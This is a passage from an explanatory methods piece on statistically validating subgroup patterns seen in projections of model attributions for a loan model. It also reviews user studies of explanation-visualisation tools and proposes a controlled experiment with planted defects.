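where $m$ is an average attribution vector from the first 5,000 applicants. This measures how far each person is along the line from the rest to the island. The analyst then draws a histogram of $s_i$ for the 5,000 applicants set aside earlier. A separate bump of about 60 people supports the claim of a distinct kind of explanation, while a smooth tail means that the projection cut off one end of a continuum. This works without deciding who belongs to the island in the second half, so the brush can't influence the result. Using the first half for the histogram would be less reliable, because with many columns some direction will separate almost any 60 people from the rest.

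### Exploring and confirming

So far the analyst has tested only the island. The claim that income counts differently for the brushed applicants needs a separate test, and an ordinary significance test on them would be circular.

Suppose 200 applicants have income attributions that follow a single bell curve, with no groups. An analyst splits them at the average and compares the two halves. The halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, and a t-test gives a t-value of about 19 and a p-value far below one in a billion. The test assumes the analyst chose the groups without looking at the attributions. Brushing an island on an attribution projection breaks this assumption in a less obvious way, because the attributions determined where the points appear.

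*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of 71 papers, found t-tests on PCA output in published research and calls such data "double-dipped". It distinguishes three ways of working with projections. In one, researchers explore a projection and then test what they find in another way. In a study of a drug's effect on fly brains, for example, the team used PCA to choose which molecules to examine, then measured and tested those molecules separately.

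Others treat the plot itself as confirmation. One team projected an electronic sensor's measurements of honey and took the separation between clusters as evidence that the sensor could identify the flowers the honey came from. The review suggests that training a classifier on all the columns may be a better way to test this, because a projection discards information.

A third group of people first colours the plot by a known label, such as healthy or diseased tissue. If the labelled groups separate, they trust the plot and look for new patterns in it. This is weak support for those patterns, because a plot can separate two known groups correctly and still wrongly split one of them in two. The check is even weaker with SHAP values, because approved and rejected applicants tend to separate even when the plot is wrong in other ways.

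### A held-out half and a permutation test

The analyst can test the pattern fairly on the applicants set aside earlier, but only without using their attributions to identify the subgroup. Choosing the held-out applicants whose attributions most resemble the island's would repeat the circularity with new data. The analyst should instead define the island by input features, for example with a decision tree, and fix that definition before looking at the held-out half.

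Suppose the subgroup is defined by `years_in_job < 2 AND debt_ratio > 0.4`. Testing the attribution for debt ratio would be nearly pointless, because almost any model that uses debt ratio will give these people different attributions for it than it gives other applicants. The attribution for income is a better test because income is not part of the condition. The analyst writes down one claim, that income attributions are lower on average in this subgroup than among other applicants, and then computes the difference $D$ between the two averages in the second half of the data.

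A permutation test measures how often a difference this large would arise if membership made no difference. It shuffles the membership labels among the applicants many times and recomputes the difference each time. With $B$ shuffles,

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with }|D_b|\ge|D|}{B+1}$$

In a small example, three subgroup members have attributions of −0.12, −0.10 and −0.08, and three other people have −0.05, −0.03 and +0.02. The averages are −0.10 and −0.02, so $D$ is −0.08. There are 20 ways to choose three people out of six. Only the actual choice and the one that swaps the two groups give a difference of at least 0.08 in either direction, so the exact p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. This is the smallest p-value possible when six distinct values are split three and three, so even a clear difference between groups this small is weak evidence.

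In the bank example, suppose the condition selects 55 people in the second half and $D$ is −0.04. If 12 of 9,999 shuffles produce a difference at least that large, $p$ is 13/10,000 = 0.0013. The difference is probably not due to chance, although it is less than half the −0.10 the analyst first noticed.

The difference may still exist only because recent hires earn less. To test this, the analyst can divide applicants into narrow income bands, compare recent hires with other applicants inside each band, and shuffle labels only within bands. If the difference disappears, it came from the incomes. If it remains, the model probably combines income with one of the other features.

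The same test works for explanation quality, using each applicant's instability or prediction gap instead of the attribution. The p-value should be reported with a confidence interval for the difference, because with thousands of applicants even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

If someone applied twice, both applications must go into the same half, so that the second half contains only new people. If the analyst has already seen a plot of all 10,000 applicants, the second half is no longer new, and next year's applicants would be a better test. Holding data back also makes estimates less precise, since an average based on half as many people has a standard error about 1.4 times as large.

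### Twelve subgroups and twenty features

An analyst who compares 12 subgroups on 20 features makes 240 comparisons. If no differences exist and each test uses the 5% level, then on average

$$12\times20\times0.05=12$$

of them will be significant by chance. If 30 turn out significant, as many as about 12 could be false, and the p-values don't show which.

Twelve is the average number of false findings. False findings tend to occur together because an applicant's SHAP values add up to a fixed total and the subgroups may overlap, so one analysis might produce none and another 40.

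The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 240 tests, the new threshold is about 0.0002, which a permutation test can reach only with at least 4,799 shuffles. Small subgroups will rarely pass such a strict threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It sorts the 240 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its position divided by 240, and accepts that result and all those before it. Under its assumptions about how the tests are related, at most 5% of the accepted findings will be false on average.

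A third option, also based on permutation, is to shuffle complete attribution vectors between applicants, which preserves the relationships between features and the overlap between subgroups. For each shuffle, the software computes all 240 differences in units of their standard errors and records only the largest. A difference in the original data is treated as significant if it exceeds 95% of these maximums.

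If the analyst holds out half the data, they can look at all 240 comparisons in the first half and test only the three most interesting in the second. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.05/3, or about 0.017. This works only if the analyst chooses the three before looking at the second half and reports all three results, including any that fail.

Trying many projections is also a kind of multiple comparison. If an analyst tries 20 settings and brushes the clearest cluster, a p-value computed later on the same data cannot correct for that selection.

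### The steps for one suspicious island

The analyst's island involves two claims, that the 60 applicants have a distinct kind of explanation and that income counts differently for people like them. A check can refute one claim without affecting the other. The thresholds below are judgements for this example, and the analyst should set them before seeing the results.

| Step | Result that would make the analyst drop a claim |
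|---|---|
| Recompute the attributions of the same 60 people with five new seeds | The average for income shrinks from −0.10 to less than half of that. Drop both claims, at least until a fresh sample shows otherwise. |
| Repeat the projection 100 times with the recomputed attributions and random 90% samples, then with other settings and PCA | In more than one run in ten, most of the members' nearest points are outsiders. Drop the claim of a distinct kind. |
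| Compute trustworthiness, continuity and perturbation scores for the 60 | Average trustworthiness is close to 0.5, or low continuity and high perturbation scores line the edge facing another island. Drop the claim of a distinct kind. |
| Find neighbours in the full attribution vectors, and draw the histogram for the second half | Most neighbours are outside the 60, or the histogram has a smooth tail instead of a bump. Drop the claim of a distinct kind. |
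| Apply the written condition to the second half and run the permutation test | The p-value is above the threshold, or the difference is too small to matter to the bank. Drop the claim about income. |
| Repeat the test within income bands | The difference disappears. Drop the claim that income counts differently, and report that the subgroup's incomes are different. |

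## Evidence on whether these tools help analysts

A bank could run many of these checks without drawing a projection. Linked views are worth the trouble only if they help analysts reach more correct conclusions about subgroups, or reach them faster. The main tools' designers have mostly asked experts for opinions, which doesn't establish whether the views help in either way.

### Expert feedback on SUBPLEX and Mountaineer

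Yuan and colleagues presented SUBPLEX to eight data scientists at a commercial bank, in remote interviews of about 30 minutes each. One had helped design the tool. The team gave a tutorial, walked through the loan scenario and asked about the tool's strengths and weaknesses. All eight liked the interactivity, and seven preferred having such a tool inside their notebooks.

One expert warned that a different projection method could change the outcome of the analysis. Another wanted SUBPLEX to export details of how it had formed the clusters, so that other teams could reproduce the results. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they may be over-generalising from eight people in one industry, and they propose a controlled comparison with simpler charts.

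Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020) interviewed five other data scientists for an hour each about an earlier version of the tool and let them explore a credit dataset themselves. Most were sceptical of the projection, and one asked what the space "actually means". Their scepticism was justified, because that version was designed to tighten the clusters, partly by shrinking the distances between reference points in the same cluster by 30%.

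These sessions came close to a test with a known answer, because the developers had scrambled some features. Participants noticed surprisingly high attributions for those features in one or two subgroups and suspected overfitting, leaked data or faulty explanations. But the paper doesn't report how many participants noticed, or how many saw problems that weren't there.

Solunke and colleagues gave three explainability experts, two from industry and one academic, a guided demonstration of Mountaineer's credit case. The experts called the tool "user-friendly" and "intuitive". The academic thought reaching the same insights without it would take a lot of time and manual experimentation. One of the industry experts, who mostly uses SHAP, saw little use for comparing explanation methods in their own work.

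The other industry expert concluded from the demonstration that some methods can detect the importance of features that others can't. This is the designers' own interpretation, which holds only for some baselines. An intuitive display can make a doubtful conclusion as convincing as a sound one, and the paper mentions no expert who questioned the baseline or the special codes that were probably still in the data.

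Studies in this field usually involve small groups of experts. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023) reviewed 52 papers on visualisation tools for machine learning. The studies that informed the tools' design had 2 to 20 participants, and in three papers the authors themselves were the experts.

### What approval can show

Interviews are decent evidence of whether a tool fits into analysts' work, which features it lacks and which displays confuse them. They can't show that the tool makes analysts' conclusions more accurate, because nobody compared the experts' conclusions with a known answer or with those they would have reached using simpler charts.

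Satisfaction ratings are a poor measure of whether explanations improve accuracy. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared people who received explanations they could act on, explanations with no useful content, or no explanations. In the test phase, people given explanations they could act on made the smallest errors. Those given explanations with no useful content made the largest, averaging 3.05 per selection, compared with 2.87 for those given no explanation. Yet the three groups' satisfaction with the practice session didn't differ significantly.

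Sivaraman and colleagues observed 13 data scientists using Divisi. Nine used its map of the data, and six of those nine used it to discard subgroups that covered much the same cases. One participant said that without the map they would have thought their subgroups were representative, but it showed many errors that the subgroups didn't cover.

A projection could plausibly help in this way, although a simple count of the uncovered errors would give the same warning. Five of the 13 also wondered whether the patterns they saw could be due to chance, and Divisi gave them no way to check.

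### Parallel Embeddings against the Embedding Projector

*Parallel Embeddings* (Arendt, Nur and colleagues, 2020) reports a controlled experiment in which 24 graduate students in computer science and data science studied a neural network that identifies ten breeds of dog. Half compared the network at an early and a late stage of training, and the other half compared two of its layers.

Each student used two tools, in an order that varied between students. The Embedding Projector, a free tool in TensorBoard, displays a projection as individual points, so the students opened one projection on each of two monitors. Parallel Embeddings groups the points into clusters and draws lines between the two projections to show where the same images appear in each.

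The students had to name the breeds that the network most often got right or wrong, and those whose classification had improved or worsened. The researchers checked their responses against answers known from 1,000 test images, measuring precision (the share of a student's answers that were correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the student found).

Students did better on average with Parallel Embeddings, but the difference was clear only for recall on the question about what had improved or worsened. They were faster with it when comparing stages of training, but not when comparing layers.

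Both tools showed projections, so the experiment doesn't show whether projections help. It is some evidence that linking them helps, since users of the Embedding Projector had to look up each image separately in the second window. But the comparison was uneven, because only Parallel Embeddings was built for comparing models. A plain table of errors by breed would have been a stronger baseline, since it would have answered most of the questions directly.

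The experiment also differs from comparing explanations across subgroups, because the breeds were known groups and the points represented the network's internal activations rather than attributions.

### Better understanding, lower trust

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested attribution charts on far more people. They recruited 818 participants online, most with little or no experience of machine learning. In the main comparison, 438 of them each saw seven loan decisions explained with one of six types of chart, including LIME's bar chart and two SHAP charts. The model was biased against women, recommending loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set.

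For each decision, participants said whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards approval or rejection. They also rated their trust in the model and answered questions about its fairness. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28.

The likely reason is that they were more aware of the bias. In a statistical model with both factors, perceived bias predicted lower trust, but comprehension had no significant effect of its own. Kaufman and colleagues then ran three experiments to test cause and effect. The changes are in standard deviations:

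| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add explicit values to a chart that lacked them | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Redesign the chart so that the same biased model looks less biased | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The last row is the most worrying for tool designers, because trust rose even though the model was just as biased. Trust in the model is therefore a bad measure of whether an explanation tool works. In the main comparison, the chart type that produced the most trust came second to last for comprehension. Participants' own sense of how well they understood correlated only loosely with their scores (0.33), so asking people whether a tool helped them understand a model isn't a good measure either.

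The comprehension scores partly reflect how directly each chart shows what participants were asked about. For example, LIME displays the importance of each feature, while participants had to infer it from curves in the chart they trusted most.

Each chart explained a single applicant. The nearest thing to a subgroup comparison was one pair of applicants, a man and a woman who were otherwise identical but got different decisions. Participants had no projection and couldn't select groups, so the results may not apply to data scientists who work with thousands of attribution vectors.

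### Checking people's conclusions on new cases

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) came closest to the right method. In this study, 15 computer-science students were asked to look at groups of 20 images and describe where an object-detection model does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Some groups came from Domino and PlaneSpot, two algorithms that look for similar images with many errors, and others were random samples of the model's errors.

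The researchers then searched for a wider sample of images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the average for that type of object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
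| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. A study like this also needs a control condition, since people were often right (35%) without help from an algorithm.

Descriptions of groups that looked coherent were no more likely to be correct. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images from an algorithm, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select the images of a given type that the model gets wrong and leave out those it gets right. Brushing an island of points can mislead in the same way, because the analyst sees the cases that fit the pattern but not the similar cases elsewhere on the plot.

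People also interpreted the same groups differently. Three students described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups the algorithms produced. An evaluation with one analyst per dataset would not show this disagreement.

The study concerned errors on images, with no attributions and no projection on screen. None of these studies has all the features that a test of linked attribution projections would need:

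| Study | People | Attributions | Projection | Subgroups | Control condition | Answers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBPLEX, both versions | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mountaineer | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Divisi | 13 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Parallel Embeddings | 24 | No | In both conditions | Dog breeds | Yes | Yes |
| Six explanation charts | 438 | Yes | No | One pair of applicants | Yes | Yes |
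| Groups of images | 15 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As of December 2026, no published controlled study seems to have tested whether linked projections help analysts compare explanations across subgroups. Recent work on projecting attributions has focused on the plots themselves. For instance, Watkin and colleagues used computed quality measures to evaluate their decision maps.

### A study that would answer the question

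Researchers could settle much of this by giving analysts datasets with known answers. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) describes such an experiment on data exploration, in which 28 analysts explored samples from an artificial population so the researchers could estimate how often the analysts' findings were false.

For explanations, the researchers would plant two things in a set of lending tables:

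- **Defective subgroups.** In some tables, the model reverses the effect of income for recent hires with high debt. In others, it curves so sharply for one subgroup that LIME's fidelity falls there.
- **False clusters.** In some tables, the attributions vary smoothly, but UMAP still draws a separate island. The researchers confirm from the full attribution vectors that there is no gap.

Some tables should contain both, some only one, and some neither. Lin and Fukuyama planted subgroups in a similar way, but they were testing the method rather than analysts.

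The choice of defects could determine the result. A reversed income effect might form an island in an attribution projection, which would favour the projection. Poor fidelity might leave the attributions looking normal, and then only the quality scores would show it. The researchers should therefore fix the mix of defects in advance and report the results for each kind. They should also use false islands that UMAP produces at its default settings rather than search for the most misleading plot.

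Analysts would be randomly assigned to versions of the same tool. The first version would have queries, attribution charts, quality scores and an automated search for rules. The second would add the linked projection. A third could add both the projection and built-in statistical checks, like the confidence intervals that *VibE* (2025) describes for comparing subgroups of images. Each analyst should use only one version, because students in the Parallel Embeddings experiment carried strategies over from their first tool to their second.

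For each table, the analyst would have a fixed time to either write a condition that defines one defective subgroup or answer that there is none. The researchers would then apply the condition to new cases from the same artificial population. The condition would count as a hit if its match with the planted subgroup met a threshold set beforehand. Any subgroup reported in a table without a defect would count as a false alarm.

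Counting only hits could make a harmful tool look useful. Suppose the projection raises the hit rate from 50% to 70% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%. If 10 of every 100 tables contain a defect, the results are:

| Version | Defects found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Without the projection | 5 | 9 |
| With the projection | 7 | 27 |

The projection finds two more defects at the cost of 18 more false alarms. It may also have made analysts readier to report something without making them better at telling real defects from false ones. A standard measure of that ability, for yes-or-no judgements, is

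$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Here $d'$ falls from 1.28 to 1.05, so the analysts have become slightly worse at it. Whether the trade is still worthwhile depends on how much a missed defect costs the bank compared with a wasted investigation.

The study would need many more people than the interviews did. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hits from 50% to 70% at the 5% significance level, each version needs about

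$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5+0.7\times0.3)}{(0.7-0.5)^2}\approx 90$$

independent judgements of tables with a defect. If each analyst judges four such tables, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the requirement rises by a factor of 1.6 to about 144 judgements, or 36 analysts per version. That is more than took part in the SUBPLEX, Mountaineer and Divisi studies combined, but a small number next to the 818 people whom Kaufman and colleagues recruited. The harder part would be finding enough participants who already work with attributions.
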